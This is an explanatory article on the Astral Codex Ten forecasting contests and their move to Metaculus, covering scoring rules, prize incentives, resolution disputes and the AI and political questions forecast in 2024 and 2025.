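# The Astral Codex Ten prediction contests on Metaculus, 2024 and 2025

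## How a blog's yearly predictions became a contest on Metaculus

The Astral Codex Ten (ACX) prediction contest is a yearly competition in which readers of a blog put probabilities on events of the coming year. An American psychiatrist who writes as Scott Alexander has run the blog since 2021 as the successor to Slate Star Codex. Since the 2024 edition, the contest has run on Metaculus, a website where users forecast public events for points and, in some tournaments, for prize money. Users type in a number rather than buying or selling anything, so Metaculus is not a betting market.

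Entrants in the 2024 contest estimated the probability that the US unemployment rate would be above 4% that November. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz entered 38% (*2024 ACX Predictions*, 2024). Another entrant settled on 60% after weighing past data, which suggested about 25%, against the projections of the Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee, which seemed to imply something like 80% (Entropic Thoughts, *ACX 2024 Prediction Contest Halfway Review*, 2024). A single outcome cannot prove either forecast wrong, so a contest needs many questions.

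A question's resolution is the official ruling on its outcome, made under criteria written in advance. Here it depends on the published rate for November. The Community Prediction is Metaculus's aggregate of its users' forecasts, essentially a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. If three users had just entered 38%, 45% and 60%, the Community Prediction would be 45%.

Some of the forecasters are bots, programs that forecast automatically, usually using a language model with a search tool and a fixed procedure. In the tournaments Metaculus runs for bots, people can't intervene in the forecasting, and each forecast must include a comment explaining its reasoning.

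### 2022: 508 readers and one list

Alexander had been making yearly forecasts on his own since 2014, according to the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2022). Each January or so he published a list of predictions, each with a percentage, and he scored them at the end of the year.

He checked his calibration. A forecaster is well calibrated if about 60% of the things they call 60% likely happen, about 70% of the things they call 70% likely happen, and so on. Sam Marks, then a mathematics graduate student at Harvard, thought calibration was an incomplete measure. In his description of the first reader contest, Marks gave the example of someone who picks a team at random for every basketball game of the year and gives it a 50% chance of winning. That person would be almost perfectly calibrated, but their forecasts would be uninformative. A scoring rule, a formula that turns each forecast and its outcome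 into a number, also rewards forecasts for being informative. People can be ranked by their total scores if they all answered the same questions.

Forecasters also have to answer independently. Mowshowitz had already assigned probabilities to the predictions on Alexander's 2021 list, and a user called SimonM had scored the two against each other, but Mowshowitz could see Alexander's probabilities when he chose his. Marks wanted many readers to work from one list so that they could at least compare their results with one another.

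He ran the contest with Eric Neyman, a Columbia graduate student who studied ways of combining forecasts, and Alexander added it to the bottom of Astral Codex Ten's *Predictions For 2022*. Entries were due by February 14. Entrants saw Alexander's probability for each event and, for some events, one from the journalist Matthew Yglesias or Vox's Future Perfect team. If they left a question blank, the organizers filled in Alexander's number. Entrants had to follow the same limits Alexander had kept to. They could not consult prediction markets (sites where people trade on outcomes, so that prices work as probabilities) or spend more than five minutes researching each question.

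Marks announced 74 events, but Alexander counted 71 yes-or-no questions and 508 entrants when he reported the results on Astral Codex Ten (2023). Marks and Neyman graded the entrants by log loss, with the lowest total penalty winning. The penalty on each question is −ln(p), where p is the probability the entrant gave to what happened. An answer of 50% gets a penalty of 0.69 whether or not the event happens, while an answer of 99% gets 0.01 if the event happens and 4.6 if it doesn't.

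After the prize emails went out, a participant pointed out that some of the resolutions did not match the wording of the questions. For example, the organizers had ruled that no Cabinet-level official resigned from the Biden administration, but the science adviser Eric Lander, whose post was technically Cabinet-level, had resigned. Yglesias had asked whether Nancy Pelosi would announce plans to retire and marked the prediction true, though she had only said she would step down as Democratic leader. Alexander decided to honor both the original and the corrected rulings. First and second place were the same under both, but third to fifth differed, so seven people shared the top five places.

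### 2023: Blind Mode and Full Mode

Alexander ran the next edition himself. He wanted its 50 questions to serve as a common benchmark for individual forecasters and forecasting sites, and he set out the rules in Astral Codex Ten's *2023 Prediction Contest*. Readers answered each question with a percentage from 1 to 99 and could enter in either or both of two modes.

Blind Mode kept the old restrictions. Entrants could not use prediction markets or look at other people's answers, and they could spend only five minutes researching each question. It closed on January 10, 2023. Alexander then published all 3,295 sets of Blind Mode answers without names and opened Full Mode, which ran until February 1. Full Mode entrants could use any source for as long as they liked. In Astral Codex Ten's *Stage 2 of Prediction Contest*, he invited them to average the published answers or run cleverer algorithms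 on them. He also included reader survey replies from Blind Mode entrants who had given permission, so that people could, for example, give PhDs double weight or exclude Australians.

About 460 people took up the invitation, Alexander reported in Astral Codex Ten's *Who Predicted 2023?* (2024). Alexander wanted to find out whether the most reliable guide to the future was one identifiable person, some mathematical combination of many people, or something else. Ezra Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, started from prices on Manifold, a play-money prediction market, and compared them with the answers of the superforecasters (people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments) in the Blind Mode file. He kept only those superforecasters who had put the chance of a rise in the S&P 500 and in Bitcoin between 30% and 80%, because he thought any other answer was unreasonable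 if markets are efficient. Then he overrode the result wherever he strongly disagreed with it. Douglas Campbell, who finished above Karger, said he had done little research and had looked up a few questions on Metaculus.

A skipped question now earned an average score instead of defaulting to Alexander's forecast. He had complained, half seriously, that the old rule put him at a disadvantage because everyone else could see his forecasts and fall back on them. Entrants also had to answer at least a quarter of the questions. Alexander planned at least four $500 prizes, one for a participant drawn at random.

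Metaculus played a minor part that year. It posted the 50 questions on its site and, in *Announcing the ACX 2023 Prediction Contest!* (2022), described itself as a partner. But readers had to fill in Alexander's Google Form to enter the contest; forecasting on Metaculus did not count as an entry. Under the rules in Metaculus' *ACX 2023 Prediction Contest* (2022), every question resolved according to Alexander's judgment, he alone decided the winners and payouts, and the site's leaderboard was for information only.

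### Two lists of winners

Neyman also scored the 2023 entries, this time with Metaculus's scoring function, which entrants had not known he would use. In his web app for exploring the answers, *ACX 2023 prediction contest*, Jordan Breffle assumed that the judges would use the Brier score. This is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome (0 or 1), averaged over questions. Breffle explained in the comments on Astral Codex Ten that Alexander had never announced a method.

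Getting the scores to thousands of people took a lot of work. The man who had built the previous year's lookup tool didn't have time to do it again, so Alexander posted a spreadsheet that listed scores by the optional ID keys some entrants had supplied. Readers soon noticed that some of the keys were email addresses. Eventually a volunteer, Leon, arranged to email everyone.

During that mailing, the organizers discovered that the scoring criteria could be read in two ways. One reading produced the winners Alexander had already named. He wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 320* that the other produced different winners, including Shahar Avin of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and Datscilly, one of the Pro Forecasters whom Metaculus selects for their strong records and pays. Karger rose to first place in Full Mode, and Adam, a software product manager, moved from eighth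 to first in Blind Mode.

Alexander did not say how the two algorithms differed. They may have scored skipped questions differently, though the evidence is slight. Adam had the best score of anyone who answered all fifty questions. The original Blind Mode winner, a data analyst from Chicago who had entered as "Small Singapore" and did not check his email for a month, said in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 323* that he had skipped questions he knew nothing about.

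### Metaculus takes over

The contest moved to Metaculus for its 2024 edition, which opened on January 1, 2024. Metaculus wrote in *ACX 2024 Prediction Contest* (2024) that Alexander had invited it to oversee the contest. By January 19, more than 1,000 people had entered, according to Metaculus' *Share Your 2024 Forecasts* (2024).

Neither Alexander nor Metaculus gave a reason when they announced the move. Workload is the most likely explanation, though this is an inference. Alexander published the 2023 results after the next contest had closed, and he hoped to have time to be more involved in 2025. He later wrote in *Suggest Questions For Metaculus/ACX Forecasting Contest* that the partnership had "drifted towards them doing all the work", and that he liked it that way. The double list of winners cannot have been a reason, because it was discovered after the 2024 deadline.

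Each question now had its own page on Metaculus, where entrants typed in their forecasts. Metaculus decided the outcomes, calculated the scores (by peer score, which compares a forecaster with the others on the same question), announced the winners and paid the prizes. Under its general competition rules, Metaculus judges entries by algorithm, rather than at one person's discretion, unless it has specifically announced a panel of judges. Alexander also gave up control of the timetable. When he launched the next edition in Astral Codex Ten's *Try The 2025 ACX/Metaculus Forecasting Contest* (2025), he could not yet name the 2024 winners, because Metaculus had asked him to wait while it sorted out some complications.

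The 2024 contest dropped the two modes. It had one deadline, no limit on research, and no rule against looking at prediction markets. Metaculus kept something of Blind Mode by hiding the Community Prediction until February 1, after the deadline. Mowshowitz used this to recreate both modes for himself. He wrote down a blind forecast, looked at Manifold, which carried the same questions, and then chose a number for Metaculus. On whether a crewed Artemis II flight would approach the moon in 2024, he began at 85%, saw Manifold at 17%, and entered 22%. Other entrants may have copied a market or never looked at one, and nobody can tell which from the ranking.

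The 2024 rules also had no second stage and no release of individual answers, so readers no longer got a spreadsheet of a few thousand forecasts that they could try combining in their own ways before submitting their own. The rules also dropped the link to the reader survey, which Alexander had hoped to use to relate personality to accuracy. He had started out wanting to know what makes forecasts good, so losing that link seems a real setback, and probably a bigger one than losing the modes.

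| Edition | Opened | Deadline | Questions listed | Prize pool | Who chose the questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | January 1, 2024 | January 21, 2024 | 42 on the contest page; 36 by participants' count | $2,500 | Not announced; probably Metaculus |
| 2025 | January 10, 2025 | January 31, 2025 | 36 on the contest page; 33 by Alexander's count | $10,000 | Alexander with Metaculus |
| 2026 | Not given in the announcement | January 17, 2026 | Not given in the announcement | $10,000 | ACX readers suggested all of them |

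Mowshowitz found 37 questions listed for the 2024 contest in early January. Part of the discrepancy arose on January 10, when Metaculus removed the Artemis II question because NASA had announced that the mission would not fly that year. This left the 36 questions that Entropic Thoughts reviewed at mid-year. The contest page's count of 42 is five more than Mowshowitz found. Those five are unexplained, but they may be items attached to the page that never counted. The gap for 2025 is smaller. Metaculus' *ACX 2025 Prediction Contest* (2025) has 36 questions, and Alexander mentioned 33.

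Counts of forecasters also differ. Alexander said the 2025 edition had more than 4,500, but the final ranking in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 419* (2026) had 2,975 participants. The difference might be because users could keep forecasting after the deadline without entering the contest.

The choice of questions moved from Alexander towards his readers. He seems to have had little to do with the 2024 set. For 2025 he worked with Metaculus to find questions that were rigorous enough to judge fairly and broad enough for everyone to have a view. For 2026 the organizers asked readers for suggestions and awarded the ten best contributors between $150 and $700 each, $3,000 in all, according to Astral Codex Ten's *ACX/Metaculus Prediction Contest 2026* (2026). Alexander asked readers for precise wording. He ruled out "Will Congress do a good job?", preferred a question about whether its approval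 rating would be above 40%, and liked best a version that named the newspaper tracker and the first update after December 1. Such wording leaves much less room for the kind of dispute that produced seven winners for five places in 2022.

Bots joined the contest over the same period. Alexander said they excited him most about the 2025 contest, because people had tested some of them in "slightly sketchy situations" and he wanted to see how they ranked against his best readers. For 2026, Metaculus invited users to enter a bot alongside their own account, and the organizers promised separate prizes for bots.

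## How forecasts were scored and prizes awarded

For the 2024 contest, Metaculus took a snapshot of all standing forecasts at 11:59 p.m. Pacific time on January 21 and used it to calculate contest scores. Suppose Bob forecast 20% on a question on January 5, then changed his forecast to 10% on January 18. His 10% would count toward his contest score, but his earlier 20% and anything he entered from January 22 onward would not.

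The snapshot kept the contest from rewarding people for following the news all year. Bob can stop thinking about his forecasts on January 22 without hurting his score. One Astral Codex Ten commenter who entered two of the psychologist Philip Tetlock's forecasting contests, where forecasters can keep updating, ended up pestering expert friends.

The rules also did not take into account coverage, the share of a question's lifetime during which a forecaster has a forecast standing. Metaculus uses coverage in some tournaments to encourage early forecasts. Without it, someone who heard about the contest on January 20 was not behind someone who entered on New Year's Day, and nobody had a reason to forecast early. If anything, waiting was an advantage, because a forecast made on the last day could take in three weeks of news, though that seldom helps much on a question about a whole year.

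Most forecasters do worse than the Community Prediction, according to Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, so an entrant who copied it on every question could have placed respectably without doing any forecasting. Metaculus prevented this by hiding the Community Prediction until February 1, after the snapshot.

The 2025 rules are less clearly documented. On the contest page, Metaculus asked for forecasts by January 31 but did not mention a hidden period or a scoring method. However, the page for a 2025 question about guests on Joe Rogan's podcast lists a "Spot Scoring Time" of February 1, 2025. A spot score depends only on the forecast standing at one moment, which by default is when Metaculus reveals the Community Prediction. So the 2025 contest almost certainly used a snapshot again, and a commenter on Astral Codex Ten also said that only the forecast standing on January 31 would count. The Community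 Prediction probably stayed hidden until the deadline, and Metaculus seems to have dropped the ten-day gap between the snapshot and the reveal.

### The log score and the peer score

Once Bob's question resolves, Metaculus works out his log score. This is ln(p), where p is the probability he gave to what happened. It is the log loss from the 2022 contest with the sign reversed, so higher is better and a perfect forecast gets 0. Metaculus then compares his log score with everyone else's to get his peer score:

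peer score = 100 × the average of (own log score − other forecaster's log score), taken over all the other forecasters on the question

Say that only two other people answered. Ann entered 1% and Carol entered 24%.

| Entrant | Forecast | Log score if it doesn't happen | Peer score if it doesn't happen | Log score if it happens | Peer score if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1% | −0.010 | +18 | −4.605 | −274 |
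| Bob | 10% | −0.105 | +4 | −2.303 | +71 |
| Carol | 24% | −0.274 | −22 | −1.427 | +203 |

If the event doesn't happen, Bob's log score is 0.095 below Ann's and 0.169 above Carol's. The average difference is +0.037, which gives him a peer score of about +4. The peer scores for each outcome add up to zero, because whatever one forecaster gains against another, the other loses.

Ann's more confident forecast scores 14 points more than Bob's if she is right and 345 points less if she is wrong. Metaculus accepts only forecasts between 0.1% and 99.9% on yes-or-no questions, which limits peer scores on those questions to between -691 and +691. By comparison, the median peer score on yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions across the site was +2 as of November 2023.

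A forecast of 1% is still reasonable if Ann has good reason to believe it. If the true chance is 1%, her expected score is about +15. But if Bob believes the chance is 10%, his expected peer score against these two rivals is about +10 if he enters 10%, −4 if he copies Ann's 1%, and +4 if he enters 24%. The log score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that forecasters get their best expected score by entering the probability they believe.

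### Skipped questions

For the 2024 contest, Metaculus added up each entrant's peer scores. A skipped question therefore counted as zero, which is the average peer score on any question. If Bob averaged +10 over 36 questions and Carol averaged +20 over 12, Bob would finish ahead, with 360 points to her 240. Had Metaculus ranked people by their average scores instead, Carol would have won, and entrants would have done best by answering only the questions they knew most about.

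Wilson and Bash, who work at Metaculus, pointed out that in one of its bot tournaments, some bots had averages good enough for a place in the top five but had not answered enough questions to get one. Summing scores still gives weak forecasters a reason to skip questions, since anyone who expects to do worse than average on a question is better off with a zero.

Many entrants seem to have skipped questions in 2025, giving up points they could have competed for. Metaculus showed 1,301 forecasters on the Joe Rogan question in what looks like late March, when the whole contest had more than 3,000, though that is only one question.

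Converting log scores to peer scores preserves the ranking, as a commenter on Astral Codex Ten told other readers, but only if everyone answers every question. Plain log scores are never above zero, so an entrant who left every question blank would get a perfect total of zero unless the organizers filled in the blanks, as they did in 2022. Peer scores don't require this, because a score of zero is average.

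### How the Brier score differs

The Brier score is the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, so lower is better. Suppose Ann gives an unlikely event a 1% chance, Bob 10% and Carol 24%. If it happens, they score 0.98, 0.81 and 0.58 respectively. If it doesn't, they score 0.0001, 0.01 and 0.058.

Like the log score, the Brier score is proper. Aldous (2019) gave the algebra. If the true probability is p and the forecaster enters q, the expected score on one question is

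p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The first term on the right depends only on how uncertain the event is, so it is the same for every contestant. The second term is the penalty for a wrong probability, and it is zero when q equals p.

The Brier and log scores differ most for forecasts near 0% or 100%. The worst possible Brier score is 1, so if an event happens, having forecast 0.1% instead of 1% raises the Brier penalty only from 0.980 to 0.998. The same change lowers the log score from −4.6 to −6.9. Metaculus prefers log scores because one of its main goals is to forecast rare events with large consequences, where the difference between a 1% and a 0.1% chance matters a great deal.

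A commenter on Astral Codex Ten gave a more mathematical reason. The probabilities of independent events multiply, so their logarithms add. A forecaster's total log score on independent questions is therefore the logarithm of the probability they gave to the whole set of outcomes. Brier scores don't have this property, but they are easier to compare across contests, so Entropic Thoughts' *ACX 2025 Prediction Contest Retrospective* used them to track the blogger's own record.

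### Five prizes in 2024

The 2024 contest split its $2,500 prize pool among the top five finishers, who received $1,000, $625, $375, $300 and $200. Metaculus noted that, unlike its other tournaments, this one did not divide prizes in line with proper scoring rules. The peer score itself was still proper, but only the top five won money, and the forecasts most likely to earn a top-five finish are not the same as the forecasts with the best expected score.

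Suppose Bob and 99 other people answer five independent questions, competing for a single prize of $1,000. Everyone believes, correctly, that each event has an 80% chance of happening. If Bob enters 80% on every question like the others, they all tie and he gets $10. If he enters 95% on every question, he wins the whole prize if all five events happen and finishes last otherwise. All five happen with probability 0.8 to the fifth power, or about 33%, so his expected winnings are about $328. Entering 95% lowers his total peer score by about 70 points on average, but it raises his expected winnings because only first place wins money.

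Real entrants disagree, which makes the gain smaller and less certain than in this example. There would still have been a gain in 2024, when more than a thousand people competed for five prizes. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, had already criticized Metaculus tournaments for encouraging people to distort their probabilities to reach the few paid places, and for discouraging them from sharing information. Peer scores also discourage sharing to some extent, since a forecaster who gives rivals a good argument raises their scores and lowers his own. Sempere also said, in a co-written forum post, that the distortion gets worse as the number of questions falls, and the ACX contest has only a few dozen.

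Nobody has shown that 2024 entrants exaggerated their forecasts for this reason, but *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (2021) reports that people misreport their beliefs in real winner-take-all competitions. After the payout changed in 2025, one commenter on Astral Codex Ten wrote that "you no longer have to gamble to be in the money".

### The 2025 prize pool

The 2025 prize pool was four times as large as the 2024 pool, but Alexander reported in his Astral Codex Ten results post that each winner he named had received about $100. First place had received $1,000 in 2024. The 2025 winners he named included the top five entrants and two bots, which finished ninth and eleventh.

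Metaculus's description of the 2025 contest gives no formula for dividing the prize pool. Under the site's general competition rules, Metaculus uses its standard formula unless a contest's page says otherwise. That formula, which dates from March 2024, squares each forecaster's total peer score, gives nothing to anyone whose total is negative, and divides the pool in proportion to the squares. *Introducing Simpler, Fairer Tournament Scores* illustrates it with a $1,000 pool and 30 questions. An excellent forecaster who averages +40 on every question gets $762. An equally good forecaster who joins halfway through has half the total and gets $190. A forecaster who averages +10 gets $48.

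The standard formula is the most likely explanation of the 2025 payments, but it does not fit perfectly. In *New Tournament Scoring*, Sylvain tested several formulas on past tournaments and chose this one partly because it gave the best forecaster 21% of the pool on average. He wanted to avoid both one person taking everything and the top 100 getting 1% each. The 2025 contest looks a lot like the second outcome, since the winner got about 1% of the pool. Squaring the totals could still have produced this result if many entrants had totals close to the winner's, which is plausible with around 3,000 people and only a few dozen questions, but no source confirms it.

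The commenter who welcomed the new payout expected about $100 for each of the top 20, falling to about $30 around 100th place. The $30 figure was probably out of date by the time Metaculus paid, because for tournaments ending after June 1, 2025, it stopped paying prizes below $50 and gave the leftover money to higher scorers. If the top prizes were about $100 and the smallest at least $50, between 100 and 200 entrants shared the $10,000.

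Squaring the total score still rewards gambling. A forecaster certain to total 100 has a squared score of 10,000. One with an even chance of 0 or 200 has the same average total but an average squared score of 20,000. Metaculus calls the method "essentially proper" when a tournament has enough independent questions, because luck then affects the total less. A few dozen questions, several of them about the same US administration, may not be enough. The incentive to gamble is nevertheless much weaker than in 2024. A forecaster likely to finish around 50th would have won nothing under the old prizes, but now has prize money to lose by exaggerating.

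The five fixed prizes for the ACX 2024 contest probably still applied, although Sylvain's announcement lists the contest among the tournaments moving to the new scoring, which would have replaced those prizes. Metaculus left the prizes on the contest page, and under its general rules a contest's own page takes precedence. The move to the new scoring probably affected only the site leaderboard.

### Two rankings and two head counts

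The contest ranking uses only the snapshot, while the site leaderboard, Metaculus's ordinary ranking, also counts later forecasts. Suppose Bob keeps his forecast at 10% until September, then sees that the event is about to happen and moves to 95%. The contest ranking still uses his 10%. The site leaderboard averages his score over the whole life of the question, weighted by how long each forecast stood, so the 95% helps him. Someone who first forecasts halfway through the year gets zero there for the first half, so a peer score of +40 for the second half becomes +20 overall.

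When a question resolves early, Metaculus counts scores as zero from then until the planned closing date. It gives the example of a question on whether a new human will land on the Moon before 2030, which can resolve yes at any time but no only at the end. Without the zeros, people could gain by starting near 100% and lowering their forecasts later. A snapshot avoids this problem because it scores everyone at the same moment.

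Metaculus warned on the 2024 contest page that the leaderboard there would not show the contest ranking. Similarly, under the 2026 rules, which Alexander quoted on Astral Codex Ten, the snapshot decides the contest ranking and prize money, and forecasts made after January 17 count only toward site leaderboards.

Alexander's results list 2,975 participants for 2025, but the table where Entropic Thoughts put its author 218th has 4,557. People who joined after the deadline probably explain the gap, since the smaller number is close to the "over 3,000 forecasters so far" that Metaculus (2025) reported in early February, right after the deadline. The 2024 figures also differ. A commenter put that year's field at 1,300 to 1,400, and Metaculus's remark that turnout had doubled by February 2025 implies roughly 1,500, but the Entropic Thoughts table has 2,087. No source confirms that late arrivals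 explain either gap, but if they do, a placement out of 4,557 is not comparable with one out of 2,975.

The complications that delayed the 2024 results apparently involved scoring. A few weeks after the 2025 contest opened, Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 369* that he had delayed the announcement while "some scores were recalculated", and he introduced the winners who had answered his email. He did not say which scores had changed or whether this affected the order of the winners. Under its general rules as of June 2025, Metaculus could correct a leaderboard at any time but would not usually change prizes or placements if it re-resolved a question after announcing the winners. If it followed the same policy in early 2025, it had good reason to finish the corrections before announcing the winners.

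## What the contests asked, and what forecasters said about AI

Politics, war and the economy made up three-quarters of the 2024 contest. Mowshowitz's *2024 ACX Predictions* and the mid-year review by Entropic Thoughts together cover 36 questions, not counting Artemis II, and they fall roughly into these groups:

| Subject | Questions | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| International politics and conflict | 10 | Will Ukraine control central Bakhmut at the end of the year? |
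| US politics and government | 9 | Will Donald Trump be convicted of a felony before the election? |
| Economy and business | 8 | Will the S&P 500 go up? Will X declare bankruptcy? |
| AI | 4 | Will an AI win a coding contest on Codeforces? |
| Spaceflight | 3 | Will SpaceX's Starship reach orbit? |
| Health | 2 | Will the World Health Organization declare a global emergency? |

All but two of the questions had yes-or-no answers. For the other two, on the presidential elections in the United States and Mexico, entrants divided 100% among parties or candidates. Mowshowitz wrote that he would not have thought to ask any of the AI questions he saw, except perhaps the one about a coding contest.

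Trump returned to office during the 2025 entry period, and several of that year's questions were about his administration. Forecasters predicted whether Elon Musk would stop advising Trump and be publicly criticized by him, and whether deportations would at least double. Entropic Thoughts discusses both questions, along with others on Argentina's poverty rate, US inflation and whether any of five technology companies would accept cryptocurrency. At least two of the 2025 questions were about AI.

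### How wording changes the answer

Small differences in a question's criteria can change a forecast substantially. One 2024 question was whether conflict between China and Taiwan would kill at least ten members of their armed forces. Mowshowitz said 5%, because ten deaths is a low bar and accidents counted. He would have said 3% for a full-scale invasion, which was the question in earlier contests. Entropic Thoughts considered three scenarios: the status quo (75% likely, with a 2% risk of ten deaths), border skirmishes (20% likely, with a 50% risk), and outright war (5% likely, with the deaths certain). Together these give about 17%, whereas the same assumptions would have given about 5% for an invasion.

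Mowshowitz first gave the Artemis II moon flight an 85% chance, based on NASA's flight record and his assumption that even a failure like Apollo 13's would count as a Yes. He was estimating the mission's safety, but the schedule mattered more, because the flight had to happen by December 31 and the traders who had pushed Manifold down to 17% expected delays.

After NASA postponed the flight, Metaculus could have kept the question and let everyone change their answer to nearly zero. A Metaculus employee explained in the comments on Mowshowitz's post that this "would reward participants who update on this news". Someone who had entered 22% and never updated it would have finished about 25 points behind someone who moved to 0.1%. Removing the question protected early entrants from that loss, but they could still fall behind people who updated on other news before the snapshot.

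Entrants in the 2025 contest had to forecast whether Iran would possess a nuclear weapon before 2026. A reader on Astral Codex Ten recommended replacing "possess" with "test", which would be "less arguable". A test would be easier to judge, because instruments around the world would detect it, while a country can keep a finished weapon secret. But a country can also have a weapon it has never tested, so the new question would have a lower probability, and a forecast would be less informative about whether Iran had a weapon, which is what most people worry about.

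### The four AI questions of 2024

Most of the January crowd forecasts for these questions are lost. Metaculus's question pages show the last Community Prediction before a question closed, by which time the answer was often obvious. The nearest substitutes are the Manifold prices that Mowshowitz recorded around January 6.

| Question | Manifold, early January | Mowshowitz, before looking at Manifold | Entropic Thoughts | Last Community Prediction | Outcome |
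|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI wins a Codeforces contest | 16% | 10% | 24% | 0.8% | No |
| OpenAI describes Q* | 26% | 35% | 46% | 2% | No |
| Sutskever still leads Superalignment | 60% | 60% | 50% | 1% | No |
| Member of Congress introduces a bill limiting language models | Not recorded | No forecast | 55% | 56% | Yes |

RyanBeck (2024) asked, *Will an AI win a coding contest on Codeforces in 2024?*, referring to a website that runs regular programming contests. Mowshowitz forecast 10%, reasoning that winning is much harder than doing well. He put existing AI at about the 85th percentile of programmers and thought it would need more than a year to reach the 99.99th. He kept his forecast after seeing that the market was at 16%.

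The author of Entropic Thoughts admitted to having no idea how the contests work. To allow for luck, he assumed that each of the top five entrants had an equal chance of winning. He then divided the future into three cases:

| Case | Probability | AI's chance of winning | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI stays below the best humans | 70% | 5% | 3.5 points |
| AI matches the best humans | 10% | 20% | 2 points |
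| AI surpasses the best humans | 20% | 90% | 18 points |
| Total | 100% | | 23.5%, rounded to 24% |

Most of the 24% comes from the last case. If its probability were 5% instead of 20%, with the difference going to the first case, the total would fall to about 11%, almost the same as Mowshowitz's forecast. So the two forecasters differed mainly on whether AI had about a 20% or a 5% chance of overtaking the best human programmers within a year. Mowshowitz had looked at the size of the gap, while Entropic Thoughts hadn't and said that most of the 24% was uncertainty from not knowing the contests.

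Metaculus resolved the question as No on January 5, 2025. By the end of 2024, the best AI rating on Codeforces was 2727, for OpenAI's o3 model, and the best human rating was 3985, according to Manifold's *Will an AI model achieve superhuman ELO on Codeforces*. These ratings work much like chess ratings, and the weaker competitor would finish ahead less than once in a thousand meetings with a gap that wide. AI has since become much better at programming. An AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Olympiad in Informatics before 2026, according to the outcome of Manifold's *Will an AI win a gold medal on the IOI*, and AI agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

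The Q* question came from a rumor about why OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. He was back within days. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 12/4/23* (2023) summarized a Reuters story that a breakthrough in a model called Q*, which had learned to do math, had led to the firing. Alexander took the prediction markets to mean that Q* existed but was not a breakthrough and had nothing to do with the firing.

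Mowshowitz pointed out that OpenAI publishes few papers, and that if Q* was worth talking about, the company had good reason to keep quiet. But even a short description might be enough for a Yes. He started at 35% and then deferred to the market's 26%. Entropic Thoughts guessed that companies acknowledge a leaked discovery within a year about 70% of the time, because it is great publicity. It lowered its forecast to 46% because OpenAI had many other experiments it could share instead.

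Metaculus' *Will OpenAI publish information describing Q\* (Q-Star) in 2024?* (2024) resolved as No. Manifold's *Will OpenAI Release a Chatbot Using the Q\* Algorithm in 2024*, a separate market on whether the public would get to use Q\*, also resolved as No.

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, had taken part in firing Altman. He also led Superalignment, a team working on how to control AI systems smarter than people. The criteria, reproduced in Manifold's *Will Ilya Sutskever still lead OpenAI's Superalignment team*, required him to be leading the team at the start of January 1, 2025. The team could have a new name if it kept the same core responsibilities, and Sutskever did not need a formal title if he was actively guiding its work.

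Mowshowitz thought this mostly depended on whether Sutskever would stay at the company. His gut feeling was that Sutskever expected powerful AI soon, saw OpenAI as the place that mattered and wanted to stay there. Entropic Thoughts considered people he had known in uncomfortable jobs. He guessed that 40% of normal people and 60% of "hyper-rational people" would leave within a year, and took the average. Neither number was based on much evidence. On January 17, four days before the snapshot, Axios provided better evidence when it reported that Altman wasn't sure of Sutskever's exact employment status. Entrants who saw the report could still enter a lower forecast.

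Sutskever announced his departure in May (Metz, 2024, *Key player in on-again, off-again ouster of OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*). The Community Prediction on the Metaculus question *Will Ilya Sutskever still lead OpenAI's Superalignment team* eventually fell to 1%.

The answer to the fourth question would be yes if even one member of Congress introduced a bill limiting the use of large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The bill did not have to pass. Mowshowitz had missed this question when he wrote his post. Entropic Thoughts gave 55% "based on nothing in particular", reasoning that the criteria did not specify much about the legislation, so many different bills could count, but that interest in language models might fade.

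Forecasters had one good reason to be cautious, since Metaculus had asked the same question about 2023, the year after ChatGPT came out, and that version, Metaculus' *Will a member of the United States Congress introduce legislation* (2022), resolved as No. The new version, Metaculus' *Will a member of the United States Congress introduce legislation* (2024), resolved as Yes on March 19, 2024. Its last Community Prediction was 56%, which is probably close to what entrants thought in January because it was recorded less than two months after the snapshot. It is unclear which bill led to the Yes resolution. Members of Congress introduced several AI bills that month, including the No Robot Bosses Act on automated decisions by employers, according to Akin Gump's *Lawmakers Introduce Slew of Standalone AI Bills* (2024).

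### Joe Rogan and Starbucks in 2025

Alexander wanted the 2025 questions to be accessible, so he promised on Astral Codex Ten that there would be no "AI benchmark #44523". A benchmark is a standard set of test problems for AI models, and few readers of a general blog know what a score of 60% on one means. Leaving benchmarks out kept specialists from having a large advantage, but it also removed the questions that measure progress most directly and are among the easiest to judge, since the answer is a published number.

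In 2025, two AI questions about everyday life replaced questions of this sort. One was whether any rationalist, effective altruist or AI safety researcher would appear on Joe Rogan's podcast, one of the most popular in the world. Rationalists aim to reason clearly and effective altruists aim to do the most good. The two movements overlap, and many of their members worry about AI. Metaculus' *Will any rationalist, effective altruist, or AI safety researcher* (2025) resolved as Yes. The last Community Prediction was 55%, with a range of 38% to 71%.

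This was one of the four questions where Entropic Thoughts did much worse than the crowd. He said he had underestimated how many people Rogan talks to, since with enough guests, one is likely to fit almost any description. He may also have forgotten that "AI safety researcher" was becoming a more common job title. These are good lessons about forecasting, but they have little to do with where AI was heading.

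The other question, which was closer to what AI can do, was whether people in the US would be able to order a Starbucks delivery through one of several major AI interfaces before 2026. Metaculus' *Will US residents be able to order Starbucks delivery* (2025) shows that about 1,300 people answered, and that the Community Prediction was 75% when Metaculus annulled the question on January 30, a day before the entry deadline. This AI question therefore has a surviving January crowd forecast but no outcome to compare it with. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten, who had liked it best of all the 2025 questions, took the annulment as a sign of how hard it is to write a question that includes every exception it needs, though a benchmark question would have needed far fewer exceptions.

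People who wanted to forecast more about AI could do so outside the contests. Ajeya Cotra, for example, recorded her forecasts for the end of 2025 in a survey about AI that an organization called Sage ran in December 2024.

### Questions from readers in 2026

The 2026 questions all came from readers, but one commenter complained that they were mostly American questions "you can find on any prediction market already".

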